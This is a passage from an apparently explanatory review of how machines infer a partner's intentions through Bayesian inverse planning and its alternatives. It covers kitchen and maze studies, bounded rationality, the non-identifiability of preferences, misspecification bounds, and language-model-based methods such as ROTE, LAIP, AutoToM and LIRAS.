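The selection came partly from the choice of tasks. People's judgements about whether a tower of blocks will fall resemble those of a slightly noisy physics simulation, but when judging which way a balance scale will tip, many people make systematic errors that such a simulation would not. Someone who reads only about the towers will overestimate how well people understand physics.

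Researchers who build these models have to choose a prior and a rule that turns probabilities into answers. Some assume that people always give the most probable answer, and others assume that people give each answer roughly in proportion to its probability. Marcus and Davis objected that these assumptions varied from study to study and that a model's fit to human judgements could depend on them. If researchers choose the assumptions after seeing the data, a close fit is weak evidence for the model.

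Noah Goodman, Michael Frank, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). They accepted that the criticisms were worth considering but denied that these revealed a systematic problem. They argued that the models are explicit hypotheses that researchers can test and revise, and that rules like softmax have a long history in the study of choice. They also denied that they were trying to prove people optimal. Marcus and Davis responded the same year in *Still Searching for Principles*, where they still wanted principles that would settle a model's assumptions in advance.

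Marcus and Davis's criticism applies to some studies of onlookers more than others. It applies most to the kitchen study, which had few scenes, a fitted β and a prior that changed between versions. In the stag hunt study, Shum and colleagues used a β of 1 for slider ratings and 5 for choices of the next move. They did so because a slider, unlike a choice, can record uncertainty, but this is the kind of decision that Marcus and Davis criticised. But they kept equal priors even though they knew that a different prior would fit one scene better.

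The complaint about flexible models applies least to GenEA. Shah and colleagues preregistered the scenes, exclusion rules and analysis, and did not fit the size of the movement errors to people's behaviour. GenEA also still outperformed its rivals when the researchers measured cost in other ways. But researchers can preregister scenes that suit their model, so a good next step would be for a model's critics to choose the scenes. Tenenbaum co-authored all three studies and the 2015 reply, so tests by unconnected groups would also be valuable.

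Shah and colleagues limit their claim to what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. They claim to have identified the problem people solve, which is finding the plans and goals that best explain an action, but not the steps the mind takes to solve it. People might reach similar answers with a collection of smaller, cruder methods.

That more modest claim fits the evidence well. Across these experiments, rival models that ignored an important part of the situation, such as teamwork or gravity, usually matched people's judgements less closely. This is good evidence that people take those things into account when they interpret an action, but not good evidence that they calculate posterior probabilities.

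### Agreeing with people and being right

None of these experiments scored the participants or the models on accuracy. Shum and colleagues did ask about the hunters' next moves, but they compared the model's predictions with people's predictions, not with what the hunters did next. People's judgements and a model's can correlate closely even when both are wrong. For example, if a cook walks towards the tomatoes to get the plates behind them, an onlooker and a model may both infer that the goal is "chop the tomato".

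To test for accuracy, the researcher has to know the partner's real intention. One simple score, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the cook did want the tomato and 0 if not. Lower is better. Take the moment after one step in the example above, when the model is at 0.93 and people are at 0.60. The better belief depends on how reliable cooks are:

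| Share of cooks taking that step who want the tomato | Model's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.24 |

A model that is more confident than human onlookers, as in the stag hunt, isn't necessarily overconfident. In the cooking task, people's caution is justified if cooks wander, but it is excessive if cooks nearly always head straight for what they want, and then the model is right to be confident. Lowering β to match the onlookers could therefore make the model worse at inferring the hunters' intentions.

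Benchmarks can test accuracy more directly. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi et al., 2025) contains questions about videos and written descriptions of people interacting at home. The questions cover the people's goals, their beliefs and what they believe about each other's goals. Human participants also took the test, but their answers were used as a baseline for the models rather than to define the correct answers. A model that combines a language model with inverse planning did significantly better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading systems at the time.

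A machine teammate most needs to infer its partner's intentions accurately, so that it fetches the plate its partner wants. Matching human judgements is also useful because, as Shum and colleagues argue, a machine that draws the same conclusions as people will behave in ways people can predict and understand. For example, a cook who sets a chopped tomato on the counter may be inviting the other cook to plate it, which works only if the other cook draws that inference.

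## What goes wrong when the model assumes a rational partner?

A model that expects a rational partner can become confident in the wrong intention when the partner plans badly, wants something the modeller never listed, or changes their mind. The softmax rule allows for some error by giving every poor action a small probability, but it treats mistakes as independent of each other. A cook who forgets the knife, for example, makes a single mistake that affects the next ten steps. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges that the rule covers only unsystematic departures from the best plan.

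### A partner who plans only a few steps ahead

Suppose a tomato is on a chopping board five steps to the east, next to the plates, and the only knife is five steps to the west. A cook who wants to chop the tomato should fetch the knife first. Instead, the cook heads for the board, notices after four steps that there is no knife there, and turns back.

The model has two candidate goals, "chop the tomato" and "fetch a plate", with equal priors and β at 1.3. For a cook who wants to chop, each step east has a probability of only 0.07, so the model treats the detour as four separate mistakes. The probability of "chop" falls to 0.00003, and the first step back raises it only to 0.0004. If the model instead assumes that one cook in five plans just four steps at a time and sets off without thinking of the knife, a single oversight explains the whole detour. The probability of "chop" then falls only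 to 0.17, and the first step back raises it to 0.73.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this kind of short-sightedness into inverse planning. Their model assumes that a partner searches for a plan, stops after a random amount of searching, carries out the unfinished plan and then searches again. The search is also slightly random. The partner carries out each short plan faithfully, so the mistakes come from the planning.

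An observer has to infer the partner's goal and unfinished plans together, and there are too many combinations to check. The researchers used a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a plan. After each action, the guesses that predicted it gain weight. The filter copies the heavier guesses and drops the lighter ones, but it can propose a dropped goal again if the partner gets close to it. It extends a guessed plan only when the partner reaches the end of it, which saves a great deal of computation.

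One small pilot used a maze in which players need keys to reach one of three coloured gems, and each key opens only one door. In one scene, the player forgets a key and has to go back for it. In another, the player uses a key too early and can no longer reach the gem. Eight people judged the player's goal in ten scenes, six of which included mistakes like these. Their average judgements correlated much more strongly with the new model's (0.89) than with a softmax model's (0.51). In the scene with the forgotten key, the softmax model still favoured the wrong gem after the player had turned back, because it assigned a fairly high probability to the player undoing earlier steps by mistake.

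The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. The table shows how often each model ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions.

| Task and number of possible goals | Interrupted planning | Softmax | Softmax with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Keys and gems, 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
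| Attacks on computer servers, 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary softmax model did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks because its planner could not handle so many possible states. The last column shows a version that was given in advance the states the player would pass through, so its planner could focus on them. This information isn't available in real use, but supplying it separates the effect of the planner from that of the assumption about mistakes. By this stage, this version was more accurate than interrupted planning in all four tasks, although interrupted planning had been ahead in three of them after a quarter of the actions. Interrupted planning therefore seems to help mainly by giving good answers early and with little computation.

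The players who made mistakes in these tests were also simulated, using the model's own planner. When five people played instead, the model ranked their true goal first in 79% of the gem games and 73% of the block games. That is encouraging, since the model had no earlier data on how these people planned, but it was still wrong in about a quarter of the games.

### An intention missing from the list

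Suppose a model's list of goals contains only tomato soup and onion soup, and the cook is making tea. Each of the cook's first four actions has a probability of 0.02 under tomato soup and 0.01 under onion soup. The posterior for tomato soup is then 0.94, which doesn't show how poorly tomato soup explains the actions. A cook choosing at random among five moves would be 10,000 times as likely to take those four actions as the model predicts for a cook making tomato soup.

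The modeller could add "something else" to the list and assume that the partner acts randomly in that case. The model could then detect that none of its explanations worked, but it would still have no basis for fetching a teacup. Listing every possible dish would be better in principle, but the model would have to plan for all of them.

People seem to avoid this by thinking of possible goals as they watch. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that observers come up with these goals from their knowledge of which sub-goals usually go together. Someone who boils a kettle is often making tea, so tea comes to mind. The observer then uses inverse planning to test that guess against the person's other actions. If the person pours the water over dried noodles, the observer can drop tea and think of another goal.

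The researchers tested this with a word game. As participants watched a player stack lettered blocks, they typed any English words they thought the player might be spelling, and they could add or remove guesses throughout. Each scene's letters could spell between 145 and 807 words. The model generated its guesses by completing the partial words in the stacks, then used a particle filter to discard those that explained the player's actions badly.

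For example, when the player puts an I on top of N and K, "pink" is a natural guess. If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" is still plausible under a model that only completes words. Inverse planning rules it out because someone spelling "pink" would have to move the T off again.

Each of the study's 100 participants saw eight of the 16 scenes. The researchers scored each model by how much its guesses overlapped with people's, with 1 being a perfect match. The combined model scored 0.35 at best, compared with 0.31 for inverse planning over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion alone. When the participants were split in half, the two halves' guesses scored only 0.44 against each other, so the combined model was closer to the practical limit than it appears from its score.

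These differences are small, and the better evidence for combining the two methods comes from scenes like the one with "pink", where both the people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than word completion alone. The version of the model that matched people best kept only two guesses at a time. People also held on to misleading first guesses for longer than versions that kept many guesses did. The analysis left out 175 of the 800 sets of responses, mostly from people who added guesses but never removed any, so it may describe careful players better than typical ones.

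The method also needs to know which sub-goals go together, and it drew all its guesses from an English dictionary. A cook inventing a dish would be harder to follow, because the dish may not be on any list of known goals. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list from a description of the scene. This saves the modeller from writing it, but the list may still be incomplete.

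Some goals may not be visible in a person's actions. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that an AI system should suggest possible goals and let the person correct them. Asking people to list their goals isn't enough, since they often leave out objectives they later recognise as important.

### A partner who changes goal

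A cook fetches berries and switches on the blender to make a smoothie, then decides to make a fruit parfait instead. A model that assumes the cook has one fixed goal has to explain both actions with a single dish. Allowing a small chance that the goal changes at each step, as one of the 2009 maze models did, partly fixes this. But it discounts all the earlier evidence equally, even though the berries are still a good clue to the new dish and the blender is not.

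Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, built a robot that tries to infer which of a cook's past actions still matter. It stores recipes with many possible step orders and keeps up to three selections of the cook's past actions, each of which could belong to one dish. It adds each new action to every selection. When no recipe matches any of the selections, the robot infers that the cook has changed goal.

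It then looks for a new selection that includes the latest action, dropping old actions starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes. Fetching berries fits many dishes, so it is likely to be kept, while switching on the blender is likely to be dropped. As in the stew-and-salad study described earlier, the robot takes the steps that many dishes share and leaves the cook the steps that reveal which dish is intended.

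The researchers tested the robot with simulated cooks and 30 recipes, covering all 870 ways of switching from one recipe to another. Some cooks also made a mistake one time in ten. When the cooks switched recipes, the robot settled on the right dish sooner than all three rival methods, and its teams wasted the fewest steps. When the cooks kept to one dish, it inferred the goal about as well as the strongest rival, a Bayesian method that also allows for changes of goal.

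The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from selecting past actions. The Bayesian baseline only observes the cook, whereas the new robot also steers the cook towards informative choices. The other two baselines also steer the cook, but they assume that the goal never changes. A fairer test would give the Bayesian baseline the same ability to steer.

The robot can also miss a change of dish while the cook's actions still fit the old one. In a demonstration on a physical robot, the switch from smoothie to parfait became clear only when the cook put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The cook was one of the researchers, so the demonstration shows that the system runs on real hardware but is weak evidence of how well it would work with the public. The system also requires a complete list of dishes and strict turn-taking, and neither partner may wait or repeat an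 action.

### When different goals predict the same behaviour

The repairs so far let the model account for more kinds of partner error. But a model that allows enough kinds of irrationality can explain any behaviour with any goal. Suppose a cook burns the onions every evening. All four explanations in this table predict this behaviour exactly, but they call for different help.

| What the cook wants | How the cook plans | What would help |
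|---|---|---|
| Golden onions | Sensibly, but forgets the pan | Turning down the heat |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Perfectly | Leaving the pan alone |
| Nothing in particular | By following a fixed routine | Nothing |
| Ruined onions | As if they wanted golden ones, and forgets the pan | Turning up the heat |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that more observation cannot settle the matter, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. Their argument has six steps:

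1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function, which describes what they want, and a *planner*, which turns it into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases.
2. The most an observer could ever learn by watching is the person's complete policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and simply follows the policy. Observation alone therefore rules out no reward function.
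4. Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Here, the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
5. The absurd explanations are very simple. Any program that describes the person's true reward and planner can also generate their policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into the second or third explanation in the table. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the fourth, also takes only a few instructions.
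6. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. Without them, a machine that maximises the reward it has inferred could lose at least half as much reward as in the worst case.

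The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definitions. The sixth is the weak point, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer informal arguments for it instead of a proof. A full description of someone's desires and biases is complicated, but so is their behaviour. If the desires and biases produce the behaviour, describing them may also be the shortest way to describe it. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since each has to include the behaviour and add something to it. An argument like theirs would also suggest that we can't use simplicity to identify the laws of physics, because someone could always propose a "law" that lists everything that happens.

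This reply makes the conclusion less certain but doesn't offer a practical solution. The reversed explanation is only a few instructions longer than the original, so the choice between helping the cook and ruining dinner would depend on a tiny difference in program length. That difference could also change with the programming language. And the shortest description of a brain might not contain a separate reward and planner.

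Inverse planning in the kitchen avoids the problem because the modeller makes the normative assumptions in advance. When the modeller lists "chop the tomato" and "chop the lettuce" as the possible intentions and assumes a softmax planner, a step towards the tomato is evidence that the partner intends to chop it. The argument therefore shows only that predicting behaviour successfully cannot prove that a model has identified what the partner wants, not that Bayesian Delegation fails.

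### How wrong can the planner be?

Every assumed planner will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the planner lead to small errors in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that two planners can be almost identical and still lead to very different inferred rewards. But the proof depends on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees, which is unlikely in practice.

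The encouraging result sets a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the planner

The planner error measures how much the action probabilities of the assumed and real planners differ in the situations the person actually meets. The constant c is larger when actions give clearer evidence about the reward. Halving the planner error halves the limit, so a better model of the person gives a tighter guarantee. The result depends on a condition that rules out, for example, a person who turns away from chocolate when it becomes more rewarding. Many simulated biases satisfied the condition, but a simple navigation problem violated it.

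They also tested the idea with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad, and the model had to infer where the pad was. Its error shrank steadily as the player it assumed changed from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people. Some improvement was inevitable, since the imitation also served as the "real" player in the test. The useful finding is that the error never jumped suddenly.

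Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard planners can tolerate. An error in β changes the size of the inferred rewards but not which behaviour they favour, provided the observer knows the person's whole policy. After only one or two steps, β still has a large effect on how confident the observer should be, as the earlier kitchen examples showed.

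Other errors can be much worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a cook eats a snack now instead of waiting ten steps for a meal. If the cook's discount factor is 0.9, the snack only has to be worth more than about a third of the meal. If it is 0.99, the snack has to be worth more than nine-tenths of the meal.

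Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still favour opposite behaviour. But the two sets of results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe the worst case when almost any reward function is possible, while Hong and colleagues describe the average case under a helpful condition. A cooking model with a short list of sub-tasks considers far fewer reward functions, which may exclude the worst cases. A household robot that has to learn from scratch what someone values would have less protection from them.

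### Too much to compute

In a kitchen with two cooks and four sub-tasks, a model can check every task allocation. Adding cooks soon makes this impractical.

| Cooks | Task allocations with four sub-tasks | Combined moves in one time step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 |
| 4 | 256 | 625 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 |

Reasoning about what others think also multiplies the possibilities an observer has to consider. If a cook might have any of four intentions, there are four possibilities. There are 16 if the observer also considers what the cook thinks the observer intends, and 64 with one more layer. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites this growth as a reason to describe familiar routines as short programs instead.

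In the word game, the computation needed for exact inference grows only in proportion to the number of goals, the amount of planning per step and the number of steps. With 807 possible words, 100 units of planning per step and ten steps, it comes to 807,000 units. But the number of goals can grow quickly. If each goal is a combination of ingredients, ten ingredients give 1,023 possible goals, and 20 give more than a million.

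The best available fix is to consider only a few promising possibilities at a time. In the server task from the 2020 study, interrupted planning took about six minutes to start, compared with about five hours for the ordinary softmax model. Including the start-up time, interrupted planning averaged 28 seconds a step. Ghose and colleagues' robot keeps three selections of past actions and looks three moves ahead, considering only the five most likely actions at each point. It still takes two to five seconds to choose a move, which is tolerable when partners take turns but slow for two people moving around a kitchen at once.

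These shortcuts can again leave out the partner's true intention. A particle filter with only two guesses may drop the true one after a single misleading action, and no later evidence can restore it unless the filter proposes it again.

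## What can replace a hand-built model of a rational planner?

Inverse planning needs a list of intentions, a model of the world and a planner, and researchers usually have to rewrite much of this for each new task. To avoid that work, they have tried neural networks that learn from many agents' behaviour, planners that keep separate beliefs for each partner, short programs that imitate a partner, and language models that supply parts of the Bayesian calculation. Some methods give a probability for each intention, while others only predict the next action.

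### Learning from many agents' behaviour

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network called ToMnet on simulated agents with different preferences and habits. Given a few actions by an unfamiliar agent, the network could predict what that agent was likely to do next. ToMnet learns from examples how past behaviour relates to future behaviour, so nobody has to write a planner or assume that the agents are rational.

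The drawback of such a network is that it describes an agent with numbers that need not correspond to particular beliefs or desires, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026). A researcher therefore can't change one belief and see what the agent would do.

Doering and colleagues built a network that estimates beliefs and desires separately. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who can visit 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On every walk, the pedestrian chooses a category, then a place in it that they think is open, and takes a route there that is close to the shortest.

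The network's input is ten of a pedestrian's usual walks, five recent walks and the beginning of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's desires from the usual walks, and their beliefs by comparing the usual walks with the recent ones. If someone often went to a café but has lately stopped, they may think it has closed. The last stage of the network predicts the destination using only the estimated desires, the estimated beliefs and the current path, so a researcher can mark the café as closed in the estimated beliefs and see whether the prediction changes.

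The table shows how often each method's top guess was the right destination. The pedestrians and their patterns of false belief did not appear in the networks' training data. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The hand-built model uses inverse planning, with a prior based on the pedestrian's past visits.

| Share of the walk seen | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built Bayesian model | 29.8% | 39.8% | 58.3% | 94.2% |
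| Structured network | 17.3% | 38.0% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Same training, but the last stage sees everything | 17.5% | 28.8% | 40.9% | 44.9% |

The structured network nearly caught up with the hand-built model by the middle of the walk, then fell far behind. It averages over all the steps of the path, so the arrival has little effect on its estimate. The hand-built model assumes that pedestrians take nearly shortest routes, which lets it rule out most places by the end. The researchers built that assumption into the simulation. Real pedestrians wander more, so the comparison probably overstates the hand-built model's advantage.

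The network was much better at inferring desires than beliefs. It was right 76.1% of the time about whether a pedestrian thought a place was open. But no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time. Doering and colleagues had trained the network to find the rare closed places, and it found some of them. Even so, removing the belief estimates changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point.

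Editing the estimates gave a similar result. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with those typical of another category raised the probability of that category by about 0.15 on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only about 0.02. When the pedestrian chose again after the same edits in the simulator, the network's top guess matched the new choice in only 6% to 22% of cases.

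This network gives a probability for each possible destination, unlike networks that only learn to play well with simulated partners. Most of the computing happens during training. Training also needs labels for every pedestrian's desires and beliefs, which came from the simulator and don't exist for recordings of real people. The network also cannot assign a probability to a place outside its list of 24.

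### Keeping the partner's beliefs separate

Active inference keeps the planner but changes what it aims for. An agent chooses actions that should lead to observations it prefers and also reduce its uncertainty. It scores each action by its *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

G(a) = E[−ln P(o | C)] − expected information gain + expected G of later actions

E stands for an expected value, and P(o | C) measures how strongly the agent's preferences, C, favour an observation o. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−G), which is the softmax rule with −G in place of βQ. An agent that is unsure whether a cupboard contains plates may therefore open it just to find out.

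Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave one agent a second set of beliefs to represent its partner's view. The agent tracks its own location and the state of the world, as well as its partner's location and what its partner believes about the world. If someone moves the plates while the partner is away, the agent can predict that the partner will go to the cupboard where the plates used to be.

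To plan a move, the agent predicts what its partner would do, given the partner's beliefs and preferences. It then considers how that action would change the world, evaluates its own actions and imagines what it and its partner would each see next. It repeats this up to three steps ahead. Best-response planning in Bayesian Delegation also predicts the partner's action before choosing a move, but it assumes both cooks see the same kitchen.

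The two tests took place on a grid of nine squares. In the first, two agents had to swap opposite corners, and a collision would leave both permanently stuck. Two ordinary agents each took the shortest route through the centre and collided. When one of them could model the other, it went round the edge and both arrived. In the second test, both agents knew of one apple, which only one of them could eat. The agent with the partner model expected to lose the race to it and searched elsewhere, and both found an apple.

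These tests are illustrations and provide little evidence, since Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs. They also told the agent its partner's goals, so it reasoned from a known intention to a likely action, the reverse of inferring an intention. The partner did not model the agent in return, so the tests don't show what happens when each agent expects the other to go straight ahead.

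The designer still has to supply the partner's preferences and a model of how the world works. The calculation gives probabilities for the partner's next action and the agent's own, but not for the partner's goals. The amount of computation grows with the number of agents, as in the kitchen example, and with every step the planner looks ahead. Two agents with nine possible moves each have more than half a million combinations over three steps, although the planner skips the unlikely ones.

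### Behaviour as a short program

Someone waiting at a pedestrian crossing will probably walk when the light turns green. A driver can predict this without knowing where the person is going. Jha and colleagues argue that much everyday behaviour follows such scripts, and that a machine can predict it without inferring goals or beliefs.

Their method is called ROTE, for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables". A language model reads a record of what an agent has seen and done, and writes 30 short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

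P(program | history) ∝ P(program) × ∏ P(aₜ | oₜ, program)

Here oₜ is what the agent observed at step t and aₜ is what it did. The prior is the probability the language model gave to the program's text, and it tends to favour short programs. In this calculation, programs replace intentions and running a program replaces planning.

One example follows a robot doing chores in a simulated house. It first heads for the dining room, so ROTE gives more weight to programs that go there. At the third step, the robot picks up a toy. It might be tidying the toys in the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, so ROTE keeps weight on both explanations. At the fifth step, the robot puts the toy on a chair, and the "bring toys to chairs" programs get most of the weight. By the seventh step, ROTE can predict the robot's next actions just by running those programs.

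A program usually outputs a single action at each step, so one mistake by the robot would rule out a correct program. ROTE's noise model prevents this by giving that action a probability of 1 − ε and dividing ε equally among the others. If ε is 0.1 and there are 19 possible actions, as in the house, the program's chosen action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others about 0.006. Suppose the bedroom and chair programs start with equal weights. Both predict that the robot will pick up the toy, so their weights stay equal when it does. If the robot then puts the toy on a chair, the chair program's weight rises to 0.99.

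This noise model is cruder than the softmax rule, since a slightly inefficient move counts against a program as heavily as an absurd one. But a program can include a systematic error, such as always going to the chopping board before fetching the knife.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in the house and in a simpler grid world, where agents patrolled or moved coloured blocks. They compared it with asking a language model to predict the next action directly, and with *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to do inverse planning. The table shows the share of actions that the best-scoring version of each method predicted correctly.

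| | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Grid world, people, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| House, simulated agents, next action | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The grid world has six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. ROTE predicted people's actions correctly about twice as often, but was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. It also did significantly better than a network trained to imitate the agents.

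The comparison puts AutoToM at a disadvantage because all the methods used small language models, whereas AutoToM originally used the much larger GPT-4o. With two of the three small models, AutoToM scored exactly zero in every test, which suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. The results show that ROTE works well with a small model, but not that programs are better than inverse planning in general.

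In the human study, ten people acted out their own interpretations of the ten grid-world scripts, without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a run and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted the players' next actions about as accurately as these observers did, although the observers had also seen three other runs by the same player and ROTE had not.

This is a good result for a method with no model of what people want, but the task suited it because the players were acting out scripts, which is the kind of behaviour ROTE looks for. ROTE did better than the observers on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, but worse when the player had a goal, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. A cook making a salad is more like the player with a goal. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit goal-directed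 behaviour better when the agent sees only part of the scene.

They also checked whether ROTE was just exploiting repetition in the scripts. Its accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how often an agent repeated an action (0.06), but modestly correlated with how often the agent returned to the same situation (0.30). A second test gives better evidence. ROTE watched an agent in one layout, then predicted its behaviour in another without writing any new programs. It did worse than in the original layout, but still better than its rivals.

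ROTE's first prediction is slow because it involves writing and checking 30 programs. Later predictions only require running the code, so ROTE was much faster than the other language-model methods at predicting many steps. The user still has to describe the scene in text or coordinates, list the available actions and specify a format for the programs.

ROTE predicts an agent's next action. Some of its programs have a recognisable purpose, like bringing toys to chairs, but others don't. For example, one program in Jha and colleagues' paper moves to a random free square and picks up any block it lands on. In the house, ROTE also predicted only the type of action, such as "pick up", not the object. A partner deciding whether to fetch a plate would often need to know the object too.

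### Language models inside inverse planning

A language model can also supply the parts of inverse planning that are hardest to write by hand, while the rest of the method stays the same. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents LAIP, in which the language model proposes possible intentions and estimates how likely an action would be given each one. In AutoToM, the language model also decides which beliefs and goals to consider. In LIRAS, by Ying and colleagues, the language model writes both the list of goals and a world model, and a planner computes the probabilities.

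| | Candidate mental states | World model | Probability of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP | Language model | Described in the prompt | Language model |
| AutoToM | Language model | Drawn from the story by the language model | Language model |
| LIRAS | Language model | Written as code by the language model | Planner |

All three then compute a posterior by Bayesian inference, and LAIP shows why this last step matters. Gelpí and colleagues adapted the food-truck scenario to Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. A diner who passes the open Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and returns to the Chinese one probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

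The researchers had GPT-4o write 20 possible preferences. LAIP assigned this one a probability of 48.4% given the diner's walk. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when the researchers asked for the probabilities directly. LAIP's probability dropped to 0.3% if the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back.

In a second experiment, seven language models each judged ten walks. LAIP's probabilities correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model at 0.94 when it used GPT-4o, and at 0.546 or more when it used any of the other six. When the language models had to do the Bayesian arithmetic themselves, only three of the seven had a significant correlation, and none did when the researchers asked directly for the answer. The models could judge the individual steps quite well, even when they could not combine those judgements correctly.

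Gelpí and colleagues suggest that LAIP also matches human intuitions, because an earlier Bayesian model did well on similar scenes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody asked people about these walks. On a separate set of questions about what someone is looking for at home, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 74.0% for people and 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%, higher than GPT-4 alone.

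The full method requires many requests to the language model, one for each candidate preference at each step. With 20 preferences and five steps, that is 100 requests. Someone also has to describe the rooms, the possible moves and what the diner can see from each place.

### Choosing what to model

AutoToM automates another decision, which is how much of the person's mind to model. It starts with the latest action and the fewest mental states that could answer the question. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a belief, or looks one step further back. It scores each version by

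U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when all the options are equally likely. The constant α sets the price of complexity. Suppose adding a belief changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so AutoToM keeps the belief if α is below about 0.35.

In one of AutoToM's test stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model of the story leaves out her action and assigns only a moderate probability to her thinking the roses are fresh. Her use of the roses is further evidence that she believes they are.

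Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about people's beliefs and goals. With GPT-4o, it answered 80.9% correctly on average, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. When the researchers specified by hand which mental states to include, the average was 82.7%, so automating this choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o varied considerably between tests, and was less than five points on questions about short everyday stories like Kavya's.

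The score U rises with confidence in an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the language model badly misjudges how likely an action is, AutoToM may stop early with a confident but wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant explanations or misjudges probabilities when several explanations are similar. It also works from text, and when Ying and colleagues tried to use it on pictures of mazes, the language models described the pictures too poorly for AutoToM to reason about them.

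### Writing the world model as code

LIRAS turns each such picture into a grid of symbols, one square at a time. Its language model also uses the written instructions to produce code for what each action does, what the agent might want and what it can see. An inverse planner that extends the 2020 model of interrupted planning then computes the posterior. The language model therefore replaces the person who would build the model by hand, but it is not used to evaluate the actions.

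On the food-truck scenes from 2017, LIRAS's inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The hand-built model had reached 0.78 and 0.91 on nearly the same scenes, so the model written by software was about as good for beliefs but clearly worse for desires. When Ying and colleagues kept the generated code but had the language model answer in place of the planner, the correlations fell to 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires.

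They also changed the rules of the game with keys and gems, and LIRAS had to learn the new rules from the instructions. Twenty people rated the player's likely goals under each set of rules. The table compares their average ratings with the inferences of LIRAS and of o3, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. The last column shows how well the ratings from one half of the participants matched those from the other half.

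| Rules | LIRAS | o3 | Halves of the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| A door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A key opens every door of its colour | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
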